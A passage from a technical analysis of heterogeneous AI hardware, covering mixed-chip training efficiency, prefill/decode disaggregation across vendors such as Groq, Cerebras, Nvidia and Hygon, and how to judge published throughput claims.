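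| 32 H20, 32 A100, 32 Ascend | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 25 minutes |
| 32 H20, 64 H800, 128 A100, 512 Ascend | 1.15 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 150 minutes |

The gain was largest on 736 chips because the clusters differed most in size. The even division and AMP need the same number of chips in every stage, so the 32 H20s limited every stage to 32 chips. Their pipelines therefore had 23 stages, compared with 18 for HetAuto. Metis did badly because it had explored only a small part of the possible plans after 12 hours.

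These figures compare ways of dividing the work, so they don't show whether the clusters would have done more work separately. The tests were also small and short, as the model's published dimensions imply only about 19 billion parameters and each test ran for 30 steps. Synchronising at every step avoids applying outdated changes to the model, but Qi and colleagues did not test whether differences between the chips' arithmetic affect learning. If one cluster fails, the whole run has to stop and restart from saved data.

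Qi and colleagues prefer pipelines to separate copies of the model because summing gradients between clusters makes training wait. That argument is much weaker when the clusters merge their copies every 100 steps instead of summing gradients at every step. For clusters that can each hold the model, rare merging is probably better if the links are slow or failures are frequent. A pipeline is safer if the builder wants the model to learn as it would in ordinary training.

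### The Shanghai to Jinan claim

The longest distance claimed for mixed training in China is more than 1,500 km, between computing centres in Shanghai and Jinan. In July 2025, PANews, citing Xinhua Finance, reported that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink system had connected the two (*Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory releases ultra-large-scale cross-domain mixed training…*, 2025). According to the report, the system supports long, stable training of models with "hundreds of billions of parameters" and has also linked centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Guizhou.

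The report doesn't give the types or number of chips, the link speed, the length of the run, its efficiency or the quality of the model. It also doesn't explain whether the clusters shared a pipeline or merged separate copies of the model. Shanghai and Jinan are only about 730 km apart in a straight line, so the 1,500 km is presumably the length of the cable route. The production run with Di-PS involved the same laboratory and a model of similar size, but its researchers don't name the cities, so it can't serve as confirmation.

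The 1,500 km distance is plausible, and bandwidth is a greater obstacle. Light takes about 7.5 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, while a 67 MB pipeline message needs 54 milliseconds just to pass through a 10-gigabit link. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) cites OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of DiLoCo that trained a 1-billion-parameter model across two continents and kept the chips computing 90% to 95% of the time.

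The other way to cover long distances is to use a faster link. China Telecom announced that it trained a 177-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs over 500 km of installed fibre (*China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*, Developing Telecoms). It relied on a high-bandwidth connection, which a builder with ordinary 10-gigabit links does not have.

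## Dividing inference between chips

Dividing inference between different kinds of chips is much easier than dividing a training run, because the chips usually exchange data only once per request, when the KV cache passes from the prefill chip to the decode chip. Several companies now sell systems that do this.

### Why prefill and decode need different hardware

In *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026) timed prefill and decode separately for Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, on an Nvidia A100 with 40 GB of memory. The chip reads 1.6 terabytes per second from memory, so reading the model's 13.5 GB of parameters once takes at least 8.4 milliseconds (ms). The arithmetic for one token, about two operations per parameter, takes only 0.04 ms at the chip's rated speed of 312 TFLOPS.

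In prefill, the chip reads the parameters once for all the tokens in the prompt. In decode, it has to read all the parameters again for every new token, because each token depends on the one before it. The table compares these calculated minimum times with the measured ones.

| Task on one A100 | Reading the parameters | Arithmetic | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 1,600 tokens | 8.4 ms | 69 ms | 104 ms |
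| Decode of one token | 8.4 ms | 0.04 ms | 12 to 14 ms |

A faster processor would mainly shorten prefill, and faster memory would mainly shorten decode. A buyer who uses one type of chip for both therefore pays for memory bandwidth that is mostly unused during prefill and arithmetic speed that is mostly unused during decode.

Operators reduce the waste in decode by batching, which means reading the parameters once to produce the next token for many users. With about 200 users at once, the arithmetic on this A100 would take as long as the reading. But the chip also has to store a separate KV cache for each user and reread it for every token. In the test, vLLM had room for the caches of 45,584 tokens, enough for only 14 requests with 1,600 tokens of prompt and 1,600 of answer.

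Running both phases on one chip also makes them interfere with each other. In older inference systems, a new request pauses the decoding in progress until its prefill is finished, so one user's long prompt makes the others wait. Many operators avoid this by dividing the phases between two groups of identical chips. A further step is to use a different type of chip for each group.

The most specialised decode chips store the model in SRAM, a type of memory on the processor itself. A card from the American company Groq has only 230 MB of it, less than 1% of the A100's memory, but reads it at 80 terabytes per second, 50 times as fast as the A100 reads its own. Because each card holds so little, even a small model needs many of them. Usami and colleagues used a GroqRack system with 72 cards to run Llama2-7B.

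### A request on two makers' chips

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), who work at the Chinese equipment maker ZTE, built a system for chips from two makers and described it in *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving*. It handles a request as follows:

1. A scheduler chooses a prefill machine and a decode machine that are not too busy.
2. It sends the request to the prefill machine, along with the location of the decode machine.
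3. The prefill machine reads the prompt, computes the KV cache and the result needed for the first token, and copies both into its host memory.
4. The scheduler passes the request to the decode machine.
5. The decode machine fetches the data over the network by RDMA and puts it in its own host memory.
6. It loads the data into its accelerator and writes the rest of the answer.

When the decode machine is ready, it fetches the finished cache from the prefill machine. The prefill machine can start on the next prompt without waiting, but it has to keep the cache in memory until the decode machine fetches it.

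Between steps 3 and 6, the system also has to convert the cache, because the two chips may store it differently. For example, inference programs keep the cache in blocks, but block size and the order of numbers within blocks vary between makers. Chen and colleagues' software turns the cache into one long row of numbers, sends it, and then rearranges it into the decode chip's layout.

The machines may also split the model over different numbers of chips. Suppose each layer's cache has eight parts, called heads. If the prefill machine uses 4-way tensor parallelism, each of its chips holds two heads. A decode machine with 2-way tensor parallelism needs four heads on each chip, so each chip has to fetch data from two prefill chips and join the pieces. If the decode machine splits the model over more chips than the prefill machine does, the software splits the pieces instead.

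The two chips can also use different number formats. A cache in a 16-bit format that both chips support needs no conversion. An 8-bit cache halves the traffic, but the software may have to adjust the cache's scale factors.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with Llama2-7B. GPU B, with 512 TFLOPS and 32 GB of memory, did the prefill, and GPU A, with 312 TFLOPS and 80 GB, did the decoding. With answers of 1,024 tokens, this division raised throughput over GPU A alone by 17% for prompts of 512 tokens and by 30% for prompts of 1,024. It also met the time limit for producing the first token, which GPU A alone exceeded.

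The test shows that the conversion works, but it is weak evidence of a saving. The researchers don't say how many chips each side of the comparison had. If they compared a single GPU A with one GPU of each type, the divided system had about 2.6 times the arithmetic speed but gained at most 30%. They also don't report what GPU B could have done alone, so nobody can calculate the throughput ratio.

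### How long the transfer takes

For each token, every layer of the model stores two lists of numbers per head, called the key and the value. The size of the cache per token is therefore:

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes (about 328 KB) to store the keys and values for each token. A prompt of 32,768 tokens, roughly a short book, produces a cache of 10.7 GB. Sending this cache between chips takes 3.4 seconds at 25 gigabits per second and 0.2 seconds at 400.

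Cache size depends more on the model's design than on its parameter count. Llama2-7B is a much smaller model, but it needs 524 KB of cache per token because each of its 32 layers has 32 key-value heads.

A user doesn't necessarily have to wait for the whole transfer. Once the prefill chip has finished a layer, it can send that layer's cache while it computes the next one. The network then only has to keep up with the rate at which the chip produces the cache:

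required link speed = size of the cache / duration of prefill

Researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured this rate for several Chinese models in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). They used servers with eight Nvidia H200s, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The table gives the speed required for one server, in gigabits per second.

| Model | 1,000-token prompt | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
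|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 4.9 | 59.9 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.1 | 33.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.1 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 0.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 7.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The first two models store keys and values for every token in every layer. The other three do so in only some layers. Their remaining layers keep either a fixed-size summary or the data for only the most recent tokens, so the cache grows much more slowly as the prompt gets longer. Ring-2.5-1T also compresses what it stores, which makes its cache about 4.5 times smaller. Storing keys and values for every token in only some layers makes the cache about 8 times smaller again, for a total reduction of about 36 times.

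With 512 H200s doing prefill on 32,000-token prompts, MiniMax-M2.5 would need links of 3.8 terabits per second, which is practical only inside a data centre. Ring-2.5-1T would need about 170 gigabits per second, which operators can rent between data centres. Moonshot's own trillion-parameter test model produces a 0.74 GB cache for a 32,000-token prompt, about a fifteenth of the 10.7 GB above. Sending it takes 0.24 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, and prefill takes 1.84 seconds, so even this slow link can keep up with one server.

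Short prompts benefit less. Moonshot's model produces 200 MB of data even for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, because its summaries are the same size however short the prompt is.

### Where the division gains and loses

Usami and colleagues also measured GroqRack. It took about 3 ms per token in decode, a quarter of the A100's time, but was up to 39 times slower in prefill, where a 1,600-token prompt took 4.07 seconds. Prefill was slow partly because the software fed in the prompt one token at a time.

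The researchers then calculated how the two systems would perform together, assuming that the network reaches 80% of its rated speed. The table applies their figures to a 1,600-token prompt and a 1,600-token answer over a link of 25 gigabits per second, with times in seconds.

| System | Prefill | Transfer | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 alone | 0.10 | none | 21.8 | 21.9 |
| GroqRack alone | 4.07 | none | 4.8 | 8.9 |
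| A100 for prefill, GroqRack for decode | 0.10 | 0.34 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

Compared with GroqRack alone, the division is always faster, because the A100 saves at least 2 ms per prompt token and the transfer costs only 0.21 ms. Compared with the A100 alone, it is faster only if the decode chip saves more time than the transfer takes:

prompt tokens × transfer time per token < answer tokens × time saved per token

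At 25 gigabits per second, dividing inference between chips takes longer than using one chip when the prompt is more than about 42 to 52 times as long as the answer. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of one, for example, the transfer takes 21 ms and the faster decoding saves about 9 ms. At 100 gigabits per second, the threshold rises to about 169 to 203 times. Programs that read a long document and answer yes or no therefore run faster on one chip.

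Dividing inference between chips can also produce less total output than a single GPU when there are many users. GroqRack could serve only one request at a time and produced up to 336 tokens per second. The single A100 produced more when it handled more than four requests at once. With 32 short requests, the A100 reached 2,144 tokens per second, though each user got an answer more slowly. The comparison did not include costs, but a rack of 72 cards that produces a sixth of one GPU's output makes sense only for customers who will pay a lot for speed.

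Usami and colleagues did not send a cache between the two systems in this study. They note that there is no standard way to send one between a GPU and another kind of accelerator, and that congestion would add delays in practice.

### Sending only the long prompts

*Prefill-as-a-Service* examines a different combination of two Nvidia chips in separate clusters. One cluster has 32 H200s, which are fast at arithmetic. The other has 64 H20s, which have much less arithmetic speed relative to their memory. A link of 100 gigabits per second connects the clusters. The researchers compared this system with 96 H20s, running Moonshot's trillion-parameter model on both. Prompts averaged 27,000 tokens and answers had 1,024.

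In the table's best plan, the H200s do the prefill only for prompts with more than 19,400 new tokens, about half of all requests. The H20s do the rest of the prefill and all of the decoding. The table also includes a simpler plan, in which the H200s do all the prefill.

| | 96 H20 | H200s do all prefill | H200s do long prefills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 2.11 | 2.45 | 3.24 |
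| Average wait for the first token | 4.44 s | 1.74 s | 2.22 s |
| Wait that 90% of requests stay within | 9.73 s | 3.51 s | 3.51 s |

The simple plan gained only 16%, because the 64 H20s could have decoded 6.25 requests per second but received only 2.45. The better plan gained 54%, because some of the H20s switched to prefill instead of waiting. The better plan used only 13 of the 100 gigabits per second available.

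These comparisons use equal numbers of chips, but an H200 costs more than an H20. The researchers put the gain at about 15% at equal cost, which implies that they counted an H200 as roughly twice as expensive. The 15% figure is the relevant one for a buyer with a fixed budget. For an organisation that already owns both kinds of chip, the relevant question is whether they would do more work if used separately.

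The researchers don't give that throughput ratio, but it can be estimated from their numbers. A server with eight H20s can prefill 0.23 requests per second or decode 0.78, and a server with eight H200s can prefill 0.61. On their own, the eight H20 servers would handle about 1.4 requests per second, with six doing prefill and two decoding. If an H200 decodes about as fast as an H20, the four H200 servers would handle about 1.2. The two groups would therefore total 2.6 when run separately, compared with 3.24 for the mixed system, a ratio of about 1.2. The ratio would be slightly lower if a server could split its time between the phases. Mixed training rarely gets above 1, so this is a good result.

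The researchers calculated all of these throughput figures with a formula, using measured times for each phase. The formula assumes that requests arrive evenly. Real requests arrive in bursts, which cause queues, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

### Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX beside Rubin

In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a licence to Groq's technology. The resulting product, Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of 256 chips that Nvidia sells as an addition to its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that LPX was in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to use it.

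Each LPX chip has 500 MB of SRAM, which makes 128 GB for the rack. That is less than half the memory of a single Rubin GPU. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, so its parameters alone would fill eight LPX racks. NVIDIA therefore describes three ways to divide the work, and LPX does a different part of the decoding in each:

- **LPX does all of the decoding.** The Rubin GPUs do the prefill and send over the KV cache. LPX has to hold both the model and the caches, which suits smaller models.
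- **LPX does half of each decoding step.** A layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which compares the new token with the KV cache, and a feed-forward part, which multiplies the result by a large set of parameters. The Rubin GPUs do the prefill and the attention, and keep the cache in their larger memory. LPX does the feed-forward part.
- **LPX makes guesses.** It runs a small model that quickly proposes the next few tokens. The large model on the Rubin GPUs checks them all in one pass, much as in prefill, and rejects the wrong ones.

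Splitting each decoding step demands far more of the connection, because the racks exchange data in every full-attention layer for every token. At 400 tokens per second, a model with 80 such layers has about 31 microseconds for each layer's computing and transfers. *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* (Peddie, 2026) gives the time for one transfer as *A* + *N* / *B*, where *A* is the fixed delay before the first bit arrives, *N* the amount of data and *B* the bandwidth. One token's data for a layer may be only 16 KB, which takes 0.3 microseconds to send at 400 gigabits per second, so almost all of the transfer time is the fixed delay. HetCCL, the library for linking different makers' chips, needs at least 100 microseconds to start a transfer. Most builders who combine chips on their own therefore probably can't divide inference this way.

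The best-known result for LPX comes from a test on an LPX system, not a mixed one. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small Google model, with a 100,000-token prompt. NVIDIA's figures for a two-trillion-parameter model on LPX and Rubin together are projections. The company also promises responses four times as fast as on the "nearest alternative platform", which it does not name.

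NVIDIA also says that Rubin and LPX together deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB200 NVL72, a rack of GPUs from the previous generation. Some of that gain comes from Rubin being newer. The figure applies at 400 tokens per second for each user, and a GPU's total output can fall steeply when the operator increases the speed for each user, as ServeTheHome notes in a report on NVIDIA's talk at the Hot Chips conference. The comparison is therefore made at a speed at which GPUs are weak.

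Nvidia does not expect LPX to replace its GPUs. Cailianshe (财联社, 2026) reports in *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would give Groq chips about a quarter of the space in data centres for coding and use only Vera Rubin in the rest.

Amazon introduced a similar pair of its own chips on 1 December 2026. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Amazon's Trainium3 does the prefill and a new SRAM chip does the decoding. Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and a peak of 2,200 on both chips. Neither number measures how many users the system can serve or what each token costs. So far, Amazon offers the system only as a limited preview.

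### Cerebras with three makers' prefill chips

Cerebras, an American company, makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other makers cut into many chips. The third version has 44 GB of SRAM and reads it at 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) per second, according to Cerebras' *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026). Each CS-3 system is built around one of these processors. Within nine months, Cerebras announced plans to combine these systems with prefill chips from three other makers. The table shows what Cerebras and its partners promised or measured.

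| Prefill chips | Announced | Result | Basis | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium | March 2026 | 5 times as many fast tokens from the same amount of hardware | expectation | an undivided system |
| AMD Instinct | July 2026 | up to 5 times the tokens per second per watt | model calculation with Kimi 2.6 | Cerebras systems alone |
| AMD Instinct | November 2026 | 5 times the throughput per megawatt | measurement with GPT-OSS-120B | CS-3 systems alone |
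| Nvidia GB300 | December 2026 | more throughput per megawatt, without a figure | none given | not stated |

In July, AMD (2026) presented the fivefold gain as an expectation, which the companies had calculated, according to a footnote in the announcement. The November result is much stronger evidence. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports that Cerebras turned on the division in its public cloud service on 14 November and measured throughput before and after. Speed for each user did not fall, but the published graph covers only about four hours and one model.

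The baseline explains much of the fivefold gain. In it, the CS-3 systems also did the prefill, where their fast memory helps little. The GPUs need power too, so each CS-3 must have produced more than five times as many tokens as before, which suggests that prefill had been taking up more than four fifths of its capacity. Cerebras did not compare the mixed system with GPUs doing both phases. A service that needs only 50 or 100 tokens per second for each user might still get more from GPUs alone.

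According to *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* (Peddie, 2026), the newest combination uses Nvidia's Dynamo software to schedule the requests and Cerebras' KV Portal to move the caches. Nvidia says that the system will be available in Cerebras' cloud before the end of 2026 and that installation in customers' own data centres has begun.

KV Portal uses RDMA to send caches from different kinds of prefill chip. A data-centre operator can use Cerebras' software for the whole service, or use only the decode part and connect its own prefill system. Developers who don't have a CS-3 can use a program from Cerebras that imitates one. The operator can therefore switch prefill chip suppliers fairly easily, but it still depends on Cerebras for decode.

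### Chinese chips for prefill

Chinese companies have a different reason to divide inference. It lets them save their scarce foreign chips for decode. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has extended its DeepLink system from training to mixed inference, DIGITIMES reported in *China's DeepLink unifies heterogeneous chips to boost AI computing power*.

The chipmaker Hygon and the software company Qingcheng Jizhi made a more detailed claim in a white paper published on 20 November 2026. Xinzhiyuan (新智元, 2026) describes the system in *高端GPU一卡难求！清华团队联手国产芯破局，推理性能暴涨3倍*. Hygon's Shensuan 3 chips do the prefill, and "B-series" high-end chips, presumably Nvidia's Blackwell generation, do the decoding. The decode machines fetch the cache by RDMA in an 8-bit format with matched scale factors.

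The companies tested GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model, with three workloads:

| Workload | Prompt (tokens) | Answer (tokens) | Prompt / answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and simple agents | 40,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Agents with a long history | 85,000 | 654 | 130 |
| Long documents and complex coding | 200,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

Their main claim is that the mixed system performs more than three times as well as a system of the same cost that uses only high-end chips. They also report that fewer than four Hygon servers can replace one high-end server in prefill.

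These two results are hard to reconcile. The test system had four Hygon servers and one high-end server. If it takes just under four Hygon servers to replace a high-end one, the four together do the prefill work of slightly more than one. With the high-end server for decode, the system has the capacity of a little more than two high-end servers. Even if the Hygon servers cost nothing, the gain would be only slightly more than twofold. If the threefold figure refers to this system, some of the gain must come from something other than cheaper prefill. The high-end chips in the baseline may have run both phases on the same machines, where long prompts held up decoding. In that case, dividing the phases between high-end chips would also have brought part of the gain.

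The companies also report up to 30 million tokens per minute, or 500,000 per second. Most of these are probably prompt tokens that the system didn't have to compute. In the tests, 90% to 97% of each prompt was already cached, because agents send the same instructions and files repeatedly. If the count includes cached tokens, the system generated only about 2,500 to 3,800 answer tokens per second, depending on the workload.

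Coding agents can realistically reuse a large share of their cache, which makes dividing inference between chips more attractive. Prompts 200 times as long as the answers would be at or beyond the limit in Usami and colleagues' calculation, even on a fast link. But if the decode side already has 95% of the cache, only a twentieth has to cross the network, and the effective ratio of prompt to answer length falls to 10. A service whose prompts rarely repeat earlier text would need far more prefill chips and a faster network, so Hygon's numbers don't apply to it.

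Hygon and Qingcheng Jizhi sell the chips and software, and Xinzhiyuan's article reads like an advertisement for them. The claim that domestic chips can take over prefill is still credible, since SenseTime uses the same division. Confirming the threefold gain would require a test in which both systems use the same software and divide the phases.

### Keeping both groups of chips busy

A divided service can handle only as many requests as the slower of its two groups of chips can handle. Suppose the prefill chips can read 100,000 prompt tokens per second and the decode chips can write 4,000 answer tokens per second. The table shows what happens when users' habits change.

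| Average request | Prefill limit | Decode limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 4 per second | 4 per second | both groups fully used |
| 50,000 in, 500 out | 2 per second | 8 per second | decode chips three quarters idle |
| 5,000 in, 2,000 out | 20 per second | 2 per second | prefill chips nine tenths idle |

In a uniform cluster, the operator can switch some machines from one task to the other. With specialised chips, this may be impossible or very inefficient. GroqRack, for example, took four seconds on a 1,600-token prompt. Buying more of one type of chip also soon stops helping. When Chen and colleagues added a second prefill machine to a system with one decode machine, throughput rose slightly under a light load, and a third added nothing.

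A system is therefore safer if at least one of its two chip types can do both jobs. The H20s in *Prefill-as-a-Service* can switch between prefill and decode as demand changes. GPUs beside a GroqRack can take over some of the decoding when the rack is full, and Nvidia's GPUs beside a CS-3 can do other work when there are few prompts.

Cerebras (2026) wrote in its announcement with Amazon that the divided system is ideal for large, stable workloads, but that most customers have a mix of workloads, for which the undivided system is still better. The two companies plan to offer both and expect customers to send each workload to whichever system suits it.

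## Judging whether a mixed system is worth having

Developers of mixed systems usually report efficiency as a percentage, and most published figures for training lie between 90% and 110%. These figures are hard to compare because developers use different baselines. A mixed run may be compared with the same chips working separately, with the faster maker's chips alone, or with an average the developers calculated themselves.

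### Computing the throughput ratio

As a formula, the throughput ratio is:

*R* = *N* × *t* / (*N*₁ × *t*₁ + *N*₂ × *t*₂ + …)

*N* is the number of chips in the mixed run, and *t* is the average number of tokens each chip processes per second. *N*₁ and *t*₁ are the same figures for the first group running alone, *N*₂ and *t*₂ for the second, and so on. Tang and colleagues use this ratio in *H2*. To get the figures for the separate groups, they trained their 100-billion-parameter model on 256 chips of each type, with a batch of 2 million tokens.

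| Chip | Tokens per chip per second | Tokens per second for 256 chips | How the model fitted into memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 136.9 | 35,046 | no special measures |
| B | 143.7 | 36,787 | recomputation |
| C | 46.2 | 11,827 | recomputation |
| D | 99.5 | 25,472 | 8-way tensor parallelism, some data moved to the host |

The four groups together produce about 109,100 tokens per second. The next table gives the ratios for the mixed runs and the resulting output.

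| Chips in the run | Batch (tokens) | Throughput ratio | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (768 chips) | 2 million | 89.56% | 74,900 |
| A, B and C (768 chips) | 6 million | 109.03% | 91,200 |
| A, B, C and D (1,024 chips) | 2 million | 77.45% | 84,500 |
| A, B, C and D (1,024 chips) | 8 million | 104.29% | 113,800 |

The same 1,024 chips therefore appear either to gain 4% from mixing or to lose 23%, depending on the batch.

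### How a ratio can exceed 100%

Chips can produce more in a mixed run than in separate runs added together if they worked inefficiently on their own. Chips B and C had to recompute when they trained the model alone. If both could stop recomputing in the mixed run, their output would rise by up to a third, and the total for A, B and C by up to 19%. The measured gain of 9% is well within that limit.

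Chip D had the poorest baseline. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so D's 99.5 tokens per second on this model come to about 60 TFLOPS. That is 12% of the chip's rated 512, while Chip A reached 45% of its rated speed. The measures that made the model fit into D's memory took up much of the chip's time.

A ratio above 100% is a real gain for an owner whose only alternative is to train the same large model on each group separately, but few owners are in that position. Somebody with 256 D chips would more likely use them for smaller models, which fit into memory without these memory-saving measures, and the chips might then do several times as much useful arithmetic. The worse the chosen model runs on a group in the baseline, the better the mixed system looks in comparison.

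### Why the batch matters so much

Batch size determines how much of each step a pipeline spends filling and emptying. In the baseline for chip A, the batch of 2 million tokens contains about 512 texts. Four copies of the model share them, so each copy receives 128 micro-batches of one text each and passes them through 16 stages. A step takes 128 + 15 = 143 units of time, and each stage is busy for 128 of them, or about 90%.

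If 1,024 chips form 16 copies with 16 stages each and the batch stays the same, each copy gets only 32 micro-batches. A step then takes 47 units of time, and each stage is busy for 32 of them, or 68%. Raising the batch to 8 million tokens brings each copy back to 128 micro-batches and the busy time back to 90%.

By this estimate, the smaller batch should reduce output by 24%, and Tang and colleagues measured a reduction of 26%. Nearly all of the drop from 104.29% to 77.45% therefore seems to come from spreading one batch over four times as many chips. A system of 1,024 identical chips would probably have lost about as much.

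The larger batch can still make the model learn less from each token, because the model's parameters change only once per batch. With batches four times as large, the same number of tokens produces a quarter as many changes. Up to a point this does little harm, because each change is based on more examples. Beyond that point, the model needs more tokens to become equally good. At the speeds above, a trillion tokens would take 102 days with the large batch and 137 with the small one, so the large batch is faster unless it requires at least 35% more tokens.

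That much extra is unlikely for a large model. Yu and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-V3 work out to more than 15,000 texts per batch, compared with about 2,000 here. For a small model, or a training recipe already tuned to a certain batch size, the ratio at constant batch size is the safer guide.

### When another group of chips helps

A mixed system can be worth having even when its ratio is below 100%. Even with the small batch, the four types together processed 2.3 times as many tokens per second as the B chips alone, which matters to an owner with one urgent job. But the overall result can be good even if one group of chips contributes almost nothing. Comparing runs with and without a group shows how much it adds.

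Let *S* be the summed output of all the groups running separately, and let the group in question supply the share *s* of it. Without this group, the others have a summed output of (1 − *s*) × *S*. If they combine at a throughput ratio of *r*₀, the run produces (1 − *s*) × *S* × *r*₀. With the group included and a ratio of *r*₁, it produces *S* × *r*₁. The group makes the run faster only if

*r*₁ > (1 − *s*) × *r*₀

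The 0.71 threshold in the earlier example of waiting or mixing is the special case where *r*₀ is 1 and *s* is 0.4 / 1.4.

Tang and colleagues measured the ratio with and without chip D, using a batch of 2 million tokens. D supplies 99.5 / 426.3, or 23.3%, of the summed output, so the threshold is 0.767 × 0.8956 = 0.687. The ratio with D was 0.7745, so adding D made the run about 12.8% faster, a gain of about 9,600 tokens per second. That gain is only 38% of the 25,500 tokens per second the same chips produced alone, a baseline that was already poor.

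Chip C is a closer case. It makes up a third of the chips in the three-type run but supplies only 14.1% of the summed output. The ratio with C was 0.8956. Nobody has published the ratio for 256 A and 256 B chips with the same batch, so the result depends on an assumption:

| Assumed ratio for A and B together | Threshold for C | Effect of adding C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.816 | 9.8% faster |
| 1.00 | 0.859 | 4.3% faster |
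| 1.05 | 0.902 | 0.7% slower |

If A and B combine without loss, the 256 extra chips make the run about 4% faster. The result in the last row is also possible, since A and B complement each other well. The highest ratio in *H2*, 116.37%, comes from a mixture of only A and B, though with more chips and a larger batch. A builder in this position should measure A and B together before spending time on C.

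### The 98% for AMD with Nvidia

*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* compares a server with eight Nvidia H200s, a server with eight AMD MI325Xs, and both servers together. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the mixed run's throughput was 98.2% of the Nvidia server's and 0.9% higher than the AMD server's. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 94.4% of the Nvidia server's and 2.3% higher than the AMD server's.

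The throughput figures are almost certainly per GPU, though the paper doesn't specify this. The mixed run used sixteen GPUs and each of the others used eight. If the figures were totals, the sixteen GPUs would have done less work than the eight H200s alone, and the throughput ratio would be about 0.5, which nobody would present as a success. The paper also describes the division of layers as a way to maximise throughput per GPU, and says the mixed system's throughput should fall between those of the two makers' chips, as an average per GPU would.

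On that reading, if the H200's output on the Llama model is 1, the MI325X's is 0.982 / 1.009 = 0.973, and their average is 0.987. The mixed run reached 0.982, so its throughput ratio is 0.995. The same calculation gives 0.98 for Qwen. Both results are excellent, and they are better evidence than the 98% figure.

The 98% depends mainly on how fast the AMD chip is. If it were half as fast as the H200, even a perfect mixture would reach only 75% of the Nvidia figure. The two chips are so close in speed that any mixture would come near 98% unless it was badly faulty.

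The test was also easy. Models of this size train comfortably on a single server without a second maker's chips, and the pipeline had only two stages, with one boundary between makers. The paper gives no batch size, even though the mixed run had eight copies of the model and the others had four. The 500 iterations showed that the connection works at full speed once the engineers had fixed the hangs, but not how a pipeline of many stages would behave with a model that strains the chips' memory.

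### Infinigence's 97.6%

The best-known Chinese figure comes from Infinigence AI, a Shanghai company that sells software for running models on different chips. China Daily's *Seamless application of computing power* (2025) reports a "computing utilization rate of 97.6 percent" for the company's thousand-card mixed training platform but does not define the term. In October 2026, Nexithon Technologies' *Infinigence AI Pools 16 Chip Types Into One Machine* (2026) still gave the figure, as "up to 97.6%". TechNode's *AI infrastructure provider Infinigence AI raises RMB 2.3 billion in Series C* (2026), based on company materials, mentions mixed training and 16 types of chip but not the 97.6% figure.

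Utilisation in training usually means MFU (model FLOPs utilisation), the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into the model's arithmetic. The 97.6% figure can't be MFU, because well-run clusters of identical chips stay far below it. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud service, reports 44% MFU for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,152 Ascend chips.

The most likely definition is in *HETHUB*, whose first author works at Infinigence. Xu and his co-authors measured the MFU of each chip type alone and averaged the results to get a "theoretical" MFU for the mixture. They then divided the mixture's measured MFU by that average. The model they trained was a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Their chips A, B and C are not the ones in *H2*.

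| Mixture | First type alone | Second type alone | "Theoretical" | Measured | Measured / "theoretical" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and chip A, 2 servers | 56.4% | 45.3% | 50.85% | 49.6% | 97.54% |
| AMD and chip B, 2 servers | 38.9% | 28.8% | 33.85% | 31.5% | 93.05% |
| AMD and chip C, 120 servers | 38.9% | 35.3% | 35.9% | 35.0% | 97.49% |

With eight chips per server, the last mixture has 960 chips, which fits the "thousand-card" platform. Neither 97.54% nor 97.49% rounds to 97.6%, so the company may have used a later measurement. But the numbers are so close that it probably used the same definition.

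This percentage only approximates a throughput ratio, because the average used to calculate it gives every chip equal weight regardless of speed. If the Nvidia chip in the first test had twice chip A's rated speed, it should get twice the weight, which would raise the "theoretical" MFU to 52.7% and lower the result to 94%. If chip A had twice the Nvidia chip's rated speed, the result would be 101%. Without the rated speeds, we can't tell which result is more accurate.

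*HETHUB* does contain a proper throughput ratio, and it is lower. The AMD chips alone ran the model at 93.81 TFLOPS each and the A chips at 48.08. With one AMD chip for every five A chips, the average is 55.7. The mixed cluster reached at most 51.11, a ratio of 0.92. (The abstract gives 97.49% for the 768-chip cluster with this mixture, but in the results that figure belongs to the 120 servers with chip C.)

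Without the AMD chips, the remaining chips are all of one type, so *r*₀ is 1 and the break-even rule needs no assumption here. The AMD chips supply 28% of the summed output, so the threshold is 0.72. The run reached 0.92, which means the AMD chips made it about 28% faster and contributed about 70% of what they could have done alone. That is a respectable result over a 25-gigabit Ethernet link, and it is more useful to a buyer than the 97.6% figure.

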